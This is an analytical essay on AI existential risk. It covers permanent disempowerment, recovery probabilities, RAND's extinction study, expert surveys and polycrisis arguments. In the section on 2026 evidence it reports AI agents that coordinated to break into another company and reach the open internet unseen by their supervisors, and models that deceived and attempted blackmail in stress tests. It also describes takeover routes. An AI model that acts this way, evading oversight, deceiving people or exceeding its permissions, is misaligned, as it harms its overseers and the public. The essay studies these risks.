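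A public with little agency now can have a better chance of long-term agency than a public with more. A government might suspend elections during a war and let AI systems run most of the economy, under a law that ends both measures after two years and that the army and courts will enforce. Its citizens would have little agency for the moment but would probably regain it. Another public might still win every dispute with its AI systems while steadily losing the staff, records and alternative suppliers it would need to replace them. That public has a good deal of agency now but may be much less likely to have it later.

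The chance of avoiding all three endpoints depends on how much they overlap and share causes, so multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each one may give the wrong answer. If, to use invented figures, a catastrophe carried a 0.1% chance of extinction, a 2% chance of permanent collapse and a 4% chance of permanent disempowerment, the chance of at least one of them could be between 4% and 6.1%. It would be 4% if the two rarer outcomes happened only in futures that also contained permanent disempowerment, and 6.1% if no two of the outcomes happened together.

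Sienicki and Sienicki's framework is conceptual. They estimate none of these quantities, and they present their 0-to-1 scale for agency as shorthand, not as a measurement. Earlier work also separated the start of a catastrophe from its aftermath. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting; response, which keeps it from reaching global scale; and resilience, which keeps it from reaching everyone. That paper is about extinction, so a comfortable but powerless humanity would count as having survived.

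### Adding up the existential probability

Let p be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let Q now be the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent endpoints if that catastrophe happens. The probability that the catastrophe happens and humanity then reaches at least one of those endpoints is p × (1 − Q).

Humanity could also reach an endpoint without any such catastrophe, most plausibly through gradual disempowerment. Call the probability of this g. Every future that ends in an endpoint either contains the catastrophe or doesn't, so the two probabilities can simply be added:

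total existential probability = p(1 − Q) + g

This is a rule of probability that holds whatever the causes are, so it can't show that AI is dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki call it an accounting identity, and a high total would still need an argument for each of the numbers. The rule doesn't assume that catastrophe and recovery are independent, because Q is already conditional on the catastrophe having happened.

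As an invented example, suppose that p is 10% and Q is 0.99, so p(1 − Q) is 0.1%. Suppose also that over the next twenty years, power companies, hospitals and ministries lose most of the staff who can do their work without AI. This doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, so p stays at 10%, but it makes essential services harder to restore after one, so Q falls to 0.95. p(1 − Q) then rises to 0.5%, five times what it was. If Q had stayed at 0.99, the chance of catastrophe would have had to rise from 10% to 50% to have the same effect. A severity scale based on visible damage could still rate the loss of staff as negligible.

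The increase is fivefold only because the starting risk was so small. In absolute terms, the risk rises by p multiplied by the fall in Q, or 0.4 percentage points. If Q fell from 0.60 to 0.56, the risk would rise by the same amount, but from 4% to 4.4%. No one could measure the difference between a Q of 0.99 and one of 0.95, because no modern global civilisation has collapsed. Losing one skill would probably hardly change Q, since a country whose doctors can't read scans could still rebuild its railways. For Q to fall as far as it does in the example, skills would have to be lost across many fields, or in a few that the others depend on, such as electricity supply.

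Leaving out g would mean assuming that no gradual harm could become permanent without a catastrophe. If g were 0.3%, again an invented figure, the total in the example would rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. Dependence on AI might well raise g too, because people who can't run their institutions without AI would struggle to take decisions back from it. If g doubled to 0.6%, the total would be 1.1%, and more than half of it would come from futures without a catastrophe.

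A mild setback can also do damage by making a catastrophe more likely. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* considers a period in which humanity has weapons that could destroy its civilisation but no self-sustaining settlements on other planets, and supposes a 0.2% chance of a major collapse in each year of that period. An economic depression that delayed progress by ten years would then add about 2 percentage points to the chance of collapse before humanity reached safety. If a collapse reduced the chance of long-term success by a fifth, the depression would reduce it by about 0.4%. These numbers are only rough illustrations, and they assume that technological progress leads to safety. If the most dangerous technologies were still to come, and institutions used the extra ten years to prepare for them, the same depression could lower the risk.

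Q alone isn't enough to judge whether a policy helps. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a good policy could lower Q by preventing mostly recoverable catastrophes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 10% chance of catastrophe consists of 9 percentage points for recoverable catastrophes and 1 point for permanent ones, so Q is 0.90. If a new safety programme cuts these to 1 point and 0.5 points, Q falls to about 0.67 even though the existential risk has halved.

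### Could anyone show that a loss was permanent?

All of these calculations depend on identifying some outcomes as permanent, but nobody can observe permanence directly. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't show that it never will. Societies have sometimes taken centuries to recover from a collapse, and an observer halfway through might easily have thought the damage was permanent.

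Even two centuries without recovery would be weak evidence that a harm is permanent. Suppose a population has lost control of its government and has the same small chance of regaining it every year. If that chance were 1%, the population would have only about a 13% chance of still being powerless after 200 years, so two centuries of failure would be fairly good evidence that the true figure was lower. If it were 0.1%, the chance of still being powerless would be about 82%, and if it were zero, 100%. The record of failure alone would therefore barely help an observer distinguish the last two cases, even though at 0.1% a year the population would more likely than not regain control within about 700 years of losing it.

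In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) discuss a case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss of potential, and it is unclear whether this case counts. If it doesn't, the definition leaves out something that people should want to prevent for the same reasons as an existential catastrophe. If it does, a loss classed as permanent would prove temporary if humanity later escaped.

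Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. By this definition, a takeover that leaves a slight chance of escape is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, because most of the good futures have become very unlikely. Losing that chance later would be a second existential catastrophe. An escape would instead be a large gain in expected value, which they call an "existential eucatastrophe".

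Greaves considers the alternative of defining an existential catastrophe by how things actually turn out. Under that definition, someone living just after an AI-assisted takeover couldn't be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the dictatorship might prove short-lived. Greaves notes that people could still decide how to act beforehand, since preventing a takeover that would probably be permanent reduces existential risk under either definition. A government deciding what to do therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the chance of recovery, backed by some evidence, but it doesn't need proof that the chance is zero.

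The most convincing evidence that a harm is permanent would be the loss of the last copy of something, such as a language that nobody speaks and nobody recorded. Such a loss is irreversible in the categorical sense that Buhr and colleagues describe. Few of the losses people fear from AI are like this. Medical skills, for example, are recorded in textbooks, films and archives of old scans, and doctors once developed them from scratch.

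Showing that a social loss is permanent usually requires listing the possible routes to recovery and explaining what blocks each one and why it will stay blocked. A world dictatorship, for example, might end through rebellion, a split among the rulers, a struggle over succession or a breakdown of the system of control. AI surveillance might make rebellion hopeless without making the rulers any less likely to quarrel. Such a list can always omit a route that nobody has thought of, which is a good reason not to put the chance of recovery at exactly zero.

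A regime can become permanent without blocking every escape, though, if it lasts until something else causes extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe another regime that lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano erupts and kills everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that people under such a regime had a 0.1% chance of escape each year and an equal chance of extinction. About half of the time, they would die out before they escaped.

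Attempts at restoration can provide evidence of whether a change is reversible before it is too late. Buhr and colleagues cite research on grassland that has turned into woodland. The research distinguishes irreversible changes from those that show hysteresis, where a system can return to its old state, but only after people push conditions back well past the point at which it changed. Ecologists can investigate which kind they face by trying to turn juniper woodland back into grassland.

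A health service could do something similar. Switching off its diagnostic AI would not bring back the doctors' skill, and patients might get worse care for years while new specialists trained, so the loss shows a kind of hysteresis. To measure this, the service could ask retired specialists to train a small group every few years, and record how long the training took and how well the trainees did. If each group took longer and did worse than the one before, the service would have a warning while some teachers were still alive. A success would show that the loss was still reversible, but a failure would not prove it permanent, because another method or more money and time might work. Nobody can run this kind of trial on a world government, so predictions of permanent political loss have to rely much more on arguments about mechanisms.

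## Why gradual harms are unlikely to cause extinction

If power companies and food distributors lost the staff who could run them without AI, and the AI then failed, a great many people might die. Extinction would require everyone to die, including people who grow their own food and have never had mains electricity. The argument that gradual harm is unlikely to go that far has four premises:

1. People are numerous, live in almost every kind of environment and can adapt when conditions change.
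2. Extinction requires the loss of every group that could sustain itself, wherever it lives.
3. Slow harms leave people time to respond.
4. Lost skills, weak institutions and concentrated power contain no mechanism that would kill survivors everywhere.

Even a very high death rate leaves many survivors. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing the population from about 8.3 billion to 5,000 would require killing all but one person in every 1.7 million. The last survivors would also be much harder to reach than the first victims, since many would live on remote islands or in communities that had cut themselves off.

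Gradual AI harms would probably do most damage where people depended on AI most. Doctors and engineers in countries that have made little use of AI so far, including much of Africa, would still have their skills if AI systems failed elsewhere. This protection may shrink as AI spreads, and it is already incomplete, because a farmer who has never used a chatbot may buy fertiliser from a company that can't operate without AI. A fertiliser shortage could cause a terrible famine, but the survivors would need less food, so extinction would require another cause. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point more generally, arguing that a process that devastated the world's institutions would need an additional mechanism to kill everyone who was left.

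The premise about time is less secure, since governments have had decades of warning about climate change and have responded slowly. But humanity can avoid extinction from a slow harm without ending it, as long as some people somewhere protect themselves from it. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters surveyed in mid-2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe by leaving society less time to adapt.

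Other slow threats, such as pollution, soil erosion, deforestation and resource depletion, could leave civilisation much less resilient, but they seem implausible as direct causes of human extinction. In *The precipice*, Ord judged the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low. Some researchers reply that the worst climate scenarios have been studied too little to justify much confidence, and the same could be said of gradual harm from AI.

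A fall in births is a difficult case for the argument because it could end the species without killing anyone. Some scientists worry about chemicals that may reduce fertility, though the evidence is far too weak to treat them as an extinction threat. AI might lower births if people came to prefer artificial companions to partners and children. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would take about 21 generations, or roughly 600 years, to fall to 5,000. Every group would have to keep shrinking for all that time. A single community that kept having three surviving children per couple would grow by half in each generation.

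### The RAND study

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether AI could kill everyone by any route they could describe. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

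They looked at three families of scenario:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Scientific American gives the reason: even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed.
- **Engineered disease.** They could not tell whether this was a likely extinction threat and could not rule it out. The main obstacle was that isolated communities would close themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them too.
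- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** The team considered this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. It was unclear, though, what AI would contribute.

Vermeer's overall verdict is that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not completely out of the question. The team thought an AI would need four things, and would fail without any one of them:

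- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating when no people were left to maintain it.

The team thought none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This supports the argument about gradual harm only indirectly, because the study was about attacks. If a determined attacker would struggle to reach every community, a decline that nobody directs, such as hospitals no longer training their doctors, should be even less likely to do so.

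But gradual change could supply the other three capabilities. Companies might connect AI to factories because it runs them well, automate repairs to save money, and stop checking its work after years without a serious mistake. None of these ordinary business decisions would cause extinction, but together they would remove many of the obstacles the RAND team relied on. An attacker, human or artificial, that aimed to cause extinction would then have much less left to do.

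The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI far more intelligent than people would have no reason to confine itself to the three methods researchers had thought of. A reader replied that the critics should then name a fourth. That is a reasonable request, but if they couldn't name one, that would be only weak evidence that such an AI couldn't devise one. The RAND study is good evidence of how difficult the methods it covers are, but it does little to show that no others exist.

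### Weakened defences against war and disease

A gradual harm could contribute to extinction by making some other disaster more likely or deadlier. If governments let their public health agencies decline and people stop believing official warnings, a new disease might spread further before anyone contained it. If AI concentrates power in a few governments that distrust each other, war may become more likely.

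Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance this century of an engineered pandemic that reaches every continent, and a 1% chance that such a pandemic would kill everyone. The risk of extinction by this route is then 0.01%. If decades of institutional decline doubled both figures, the risk would quadruple to 0.04%. That increase is a good reason to maintain public health agencies, but extinction would still be very unlikely. The chance of a pandemic that killed many people but not everyone would rise from about 1% to about 2%.

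Doubling the second figure may also be too pessimistic. Good hospitals and ministries save millions of people in a pandemic, but the last few thousand would probably survive because they were remote and isolated. Gradual harm would threaten that protection mainly by delaying the warning. An island can't close its port in time if its people haven't heard of the disease, or if repeated false alarms have led them to ignore the warning.

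After a collapse, natural catastrophes alone seem unlikely to pose a high risk of extinction. The RAND report warns that the risk could be high even if enough people survived the first disaster, because a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to later natural catastrophes. But humans and their close ancestors were few and had only simple tools for most of their history, and they have survived for so long that natural hazards probably had less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping them out in any given year. Even at ten times that rate, the risk over a thousand years would be only about 1%.

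Modern survivors might do worse than their ancestors. Most people today can't hunt or farm, and the survivors might also inherit a damaged climate and other people's weapons. Many would have to learn quickly how to feed themselves in the first few years, when mistakes would be most dangerous. Some of the many scattered groups would probably survive, even if they never rebuilt an industrial society, because a good number would already know how to live off their land.

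### People without power in an AI-run economy

Extinction might also follow from disempowerment without a war or pandemic, and without anyone intending it. Suppose that AI-run companies produce almost everything and have no use for human labour. Governments get nearly all their revenue from these companies, so they have little reason to listen to voters. The companies buy land, water and energy for data centres and factories. Prices rise until people without an income can't afford food, and no institution will help them.

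*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) argues that AI could completely disempower humanity and drive it to extinction, quickly or gradually, and that this outcome could be more likely than not. The essay is by a researcher who worked on the idea of gradual disempowerment.

This is a more serious challenge than weakened defences because it casts doubt on two premises. A world market reaches almost every inhabited place, so it might provide the global mechanism that other gradual harms lack. Extra time would also not help people who had no power to use it.

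Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply all the resources it uses. That would change only if machines took over mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making, construction and all the logistics between them. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, and each major step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene. They expect a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any intellectual task, to preserve humanity for as long as it depends on us.

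They also concede that a superintelligent AI might decide to kill people if the whole chain were automated. So the disagreement is largely about whether people would use their chances to intervene. People might not, because each step towards full automation would save somebody money, and it wouldn't be obvious which step was the last safe one. The hospitals in earlier examples lose their specialists in the same way. Chances to intervene would also be of little use if the people who noticed the problem couldn't make anyone stop.

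Another reply is that a small population needs very little land. If half a hectare of farmland could feed one person, 10,000 people would need 50 square kilometres, about a three-millionth of the world's land. Even if they lost nearly everything else, they might keep that much because a law still protected it, whoever controlled the rest was a little generous, or the land was too poor to interest anyone. Humanity would then not be extinct, though life there could be miserable, and the loss of nearly all human potential would count as an existential catastrophe by the usual definitions.

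Spare land would not help if the AI-run economy made the whole planet uninhabitable, and the RAND team's argument against this has a gap. The team held that nobody could heat the planet that much unintentionally, partly because the work would have to be hidden from people who would otherwise stop it. But people who had lost power couldn't stop it, so nobody would need to hide it. An automated economy run without regard for human life might then cause that much heating as a side effect. This is probably the most plausible path from gradual harm to extinction, although it requires full automation, lasting disempowerment and environmental damage far beyond ordinary pollution.

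The Existential Risk Observatory makes the related argument that taking control by force can require few deaths, and that whoever has control can bring about extinction later, by any method and at any speed. Its example is the Netherlands, which had 9 million people and surrendered in 1940 after a bombing raid on Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about 0.01% of the population. This supports the first claim. But the occupiers didn't try to kill the whole Dutch population, and the occupation ended after five years because armies from outside defeated Germany. A world under AI control would have no outside armies, so rescue would be much less likely. Whether those in control would want or permit extinction is a separate question.

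Gradual harms would have to disempower people before causing extinction, so extinction by this route can be no more likely than disempowerment. As a hypothetical example, if lasting disempowerment had a 10% chance of happening and led to extinction one time in five, there would be a 2% risk of extinction and an 8% chance that people survived without power.

### Evidence from 2026 on the four capabilities

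AI systems act much more independently than they did when the RAND team wrote its report. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes agents that contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. It also reports that about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening, and hundreds of agents had coordinated to get access to the open internet.

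This is most relevant to the ability to avoid detection, since the agents did something harmful without their supervisors' knowledge. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) adds that models have behaved deceptively in Anthropic's stress tests and tried blackmail in simulated settings. Avoiding notice during a test is far easier than hiding a project to kill everyone, which might take years and involve thousands of people. Still, it is now hard to argue that AI systems are completely unable to avoid detection.

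The evidence on physical control is mixed. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the L.A. Times that people increasingly delegate even life-or-death decisions in war to AI. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a cleverer system might trick one of them into making something deadly. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that such an attempt would probably fail because laboratory work depends on many exact steps. He says that if it were easy, designing new drugs would be easy too.

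There is less sign of an AI that could manage without people. Data centres still depend on human crews, and so do the power stations and chip factories that supply them. As far as anyone knows, no AI has the goal of causing human extinction either. The OpenAI agents were trying to complete a task, and nothing about the incident suggests that their goal was to harm humanity. A system that breaks rules to finish a task is dangerous, but it is very different from one that pursues extinction after society has begun to collapse.

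AI-assisted research could quickly change this assessment. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If that also sped up robotics, the remaining obstacles might disappear sooner than Richards and colleagues expected, leaving less time to respond. The harm might then no longer be gradual, but years of gradual delegation could have given the new systems much of the access needed to cause it.

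Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in the Scripps News article that predictions of extinction are often impossible to prove or disprove. The RAND list partly addresses this complaint, because researchers can check whether a data centre could run for a year without staff, or whether agents can hide a long project from auditors, even if nobody can test extinction itself.

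### What experts estimate

Published estimates of AI "doom" often refer to different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, May to June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years | Median 5% |
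| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), same survey | The same | Median 2.4% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| 59 people who work on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and Insider.gr gives the overall medians. The survey's threshold is about 830 million deaths, so even a catastrophe well above it could fall far short of extinction. The five-year window also excludes slow declines. If an AI-run economy caused an extra 1% of people to die every year, about 5% would die in any five-year period, which might never reach the threshold, even though about 40% of the population would have died after fifty years. The forecasters who explained their answers mentioned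 engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and rogue AI, all of which would kill much faster than that.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Under the same assumption, the panel gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe with mass deaths by 2050. Authoritarian government in two countries is far less severe than the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but the gap suggests that these experts consider serious political decline much more likely than mass death.

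Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, and his estimate covers only extinction. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) quotes him as saying that present models pose a low risk and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His figure, which he gave as a personal view, is therefore not an estimate of extinction from gradual harm. In the same month, Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

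The February survey combined extinction and disempowerment in one question, so we can't infer from its median how likely either is. One respondent separated them, putting extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Everyone who answered had chosen to work on existential risk, which probably raised the median.

Older surveys have the same difficulty. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of them gave a probability of 5% or more, as reported in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that at least 95% of respondents received a question that mentioned extinction, though some critics had suspected that only a handful of people answered. In a smaller 2024 project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration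 on AI risk*, people who were worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither project asked about gradual extinction separately, and both came before the AI systems of 2026.

Even the format of the answer can change people's estimates. In another Forecasting Research Institute survey, from 2023, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people gave a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they were asked for odds of "1 in X". People seem to have no stable number in mind for this risk, so small differences between these surveys deserve little weight.

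### Whether extinction should decide priorities

Gradual harms may deserve as much attention as engineered diseases or rogue AI, even if they are unlikely to cause extinction. If humanity survives, it will matter a great deal whether people kept their skills, their institutions and their say in how they live. The essay from Imagining the Digital Future treats extinction as an overriding priority, on the grounds that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity dies out. That argument applies only to futures in which humanity does die out.

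Richards and colleagues argue that AI's present harms should come first, including surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and damage to workers. They say governments can pass only so many laws and the public can attend to only so many problems. They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however unlikely that penalty is. They would continue some research on extinction risk but would not make that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

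The comparison with Pascal's wager is only partly fair. A small risk of extinction is worth taking seriously even though the loss would be finite. A 0.1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 8.3 million, without counting future generations. Richards and colleagues have a better point about the probabilities. Nobody can say whether the chance of extinction from a particular cause is 0.1% or a thousandth of that, whereas people can measure the harm that a biased hiring system does now.

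Many AI researchers appear to share their emphasis. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 of them, in more than 90 countries, what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. An open question like this shows what comes to mind first, which may differ from what people would consider worst after more thought. It gives no estimate of how likely extinction is.

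Vermeer thinks the two concerns often lead to the same policies. He favours better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and research on AI safety, all of which would be worthwhile even if AI could never kill everyone. He rejects halting AI, because people value its benefits and the danger of extinction is so uncertain. Keeping enough engineers and doctors who can work without AI would fit well on his list, because it would prevent an ordinary loss of skill and make it harder for any system to operate beyond human control.

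In other cases the policies conflict. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on releasing AI models openly, which might help to prevent a rogue system, could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Suppose a government allowed only two companies to build advanced AI, and inspected both closely. There would be fewer places for a dangerous system to appear, but everyone else would depend on two suppliers, and a future government that wanted to control the public would need the cooperation of only those two companies. Someone concerned only with extinction might readily accept this arrangement, but anyone who thinks permanent disempowerment is the more likely disaster should first want strong limits on how the companies and the government could use their power.

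## How separate harms could combine into collapse

Most gradual harms look survivable one at a time. A country can probably cope with a hiring slump, a flood of false news or a three-day power cut. It might cope much less well with all three at once, especially if each used up the money, trust or skilled staff needed to deal with the others. Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe this way even if no AI system tried to take over.

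*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) describes the accumulative hypothesis, which holds that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) uses "resilience" in roughly the same sense, to mean the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

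Kasirzadeh contrasts the accumulative hypothesis with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt disaster. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes the world's resources to do so. One system does all the damage and can reach almost everything, and nothing limits its growth. On the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary systems each damage some part of society, such as the job market or the news, and the damage spreads from there. People could prevent the paperclip disaster by switching off one machine in time, but they have no single switch for thousands of separate systems.

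### From small disruptions to collapse

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The story runs through five stages:

1. Accumulation: Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. The richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes fill the news, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly.
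2. Interaction: People resist surveillance, so governments step it up. Anyone who has fallen for one piece of manipulation becomes easier to manipulate again. Automated trading systems react to each other and make markets swing more wildly.
3. Lost resilience: Society recovers partly from some setbacks, but it grows more fragile overall. Plans for a basic income fall short, partly because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it.
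4. Trigger: An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents at once.
5. Collapse: Markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate, and errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh compares the final change to a glass shattering under rising pressure. Once a system crosses a threshold, its own dynamics move it into a different and worse stable state, so a small push across the threshold can have an enormous effect.

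The story's trigger, blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster for even the healthiest society, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier decline contributed. If resilience had really fallen so low, a modest shock should have been enough. It would be more informative to imagine the same attack in 2025 and in 2040, and to ask which repairs people could have made in 2025 but not in 2040. A long blackout would also shut down much of the surveillance, automated trading and fake news that had done the earlier damage.

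### Bales's polycrisis argument

Bales reaches a similar conclusion in more concrete terms. He calls a set of harms that make each other worse a polycrisis, and he breaks the argument into three claims:

- AI will do harm in several distinct ways, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lower wages.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone.
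- The combined damage will cause an existential catastrophe, or amount to one.

He argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve investigation. He compares his approach to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission might fail without arguing that it will. For the same reason, he mostly sets aside the ways AI could help, so we can't judge from his paper how likely a polycrisis is.

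The argument starts from a world much like the present one. Bales assumes that power remains spread among many governments, companies and other groups, so that none can safely ignore the united opposition of the rest. He assumes that change is fast and people often fail to adapt, but that they can still engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools. He also assumes that AI agents become common but that none pursues a goal so insatiably that it tries to conquer the world. These are only starting conditions, and a polycrisis might end some of them. They make the argument relevant to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming.

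The most distinctive claim is that separate harms could interact. One of Bales's examples is a feedback loop in which disinformation makes society work less well, unemployment rises, people feel alienated, and their alienation makes them more receptive to disinformation. How bad such a loop gets depends on how quickly it fades. If the first round does 100 units of damage and each later round does *r* times as much as the one before, the total is 100/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.5 the total is 200, and with *r* at 0.9 it is 1,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Nobody has measured *r* for any loop of this kind, and the argument depends heavily on its value.

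Bales relies mainly on a more general interaction, in which one harm weakens society's ability to respond to all the others. In his account, AI could weaken that ability by breaking the social contract, insulating elites from the damage, degrading public information, or exhausting the people and institutions that deal with emergencies.

### A broken social contract

If AI raises unemployment and inequality, more people may try to get into the elite, both to escape relative poverty and to gain a share of power. Bales takes this account from Turchin and from Acemoglu and Johnson. People who fail to get in may try to overthrow the existing elite, and can draw support from a population that already feels cheated. The resulting unrest leaves the state less able to carry out its other functions.

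The evidence on whether AI increases inequality is mixed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised their output by 15% on average. The least experienced agents gained most, which would tend to narrow pay gaps within an occupation. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, used a model of the economy to study longer-term effects. It found that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing well-paid workers but increase wealth inequality, because those workers tend to own the capital that AI makes more valuable.

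Wealth inequality seems more relevant to Bales's argument, since wealth buys political influence and can stay in a family for generations. Displaced professionals matter too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. They could press effectively for reform, but they could also become the frustrated, capable people who lead revolts in Turchin's account.

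So far the conflict has been mild. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The writers won contractual limits on how studios could use AI, so a conflict over technology can end in new rules. But little can be inferred from their strike about what would happen if tens of millions of people lost their jobs within a few years.

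### Elite inaction

People with money can often pay to avoid a problem. Bales's examples are a patient who can go to a private hospital when an accident shuts the public one, and a family in a gated community during riots. Such people may not notice how bad things have become, and they have less reason to fix the problems, though they hold much of the power to do so.

There is less direct evidence for this than for his other mechanisms, but software security offers a small example. Many supermarkets control their refrigerators with a device sold under the Copeland brand. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026), a flaw in the device lets an attacker take complete control of it without a password. Copeland stopped issuing fixes for the device in March 2026, according to the same article. Supermarkets would lose food in an attack, but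 they depend on Copeland to fix the device. French investigators had found devices from the same product line among the equipment compromised when saboteurs attacked the refrigerators of about 700 supermarkets.

Powerful organisations can act quickly when they would suffer from a problem themselves. Google, for example, would suffer badly if its Chrome browser became unsafe. In the summer of 2026 it fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier. According to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433.

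The rich are also exposed to some of the harms in Kasirzadeh's story, since gated communities usually depend on the same power grid as everyone else. Elites might therefore respond well to cyberattacks and new diseases, but much more slowly to unemployment, surveillance or the decline of public services. If so, elite inaction would mainly worsen the harms that build up gradually.

### Degraded public information

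A society can't deal with a problem if its members disagree about whether the problem exists. Bales worries that AI-generated disinformation will lead people to believe false things and to distrust reliable sources. This could happen while rapid change is already making it hard to stay informed.

The best recent evidence on persuasion gives some support to this worry. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to each person added relatively little. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

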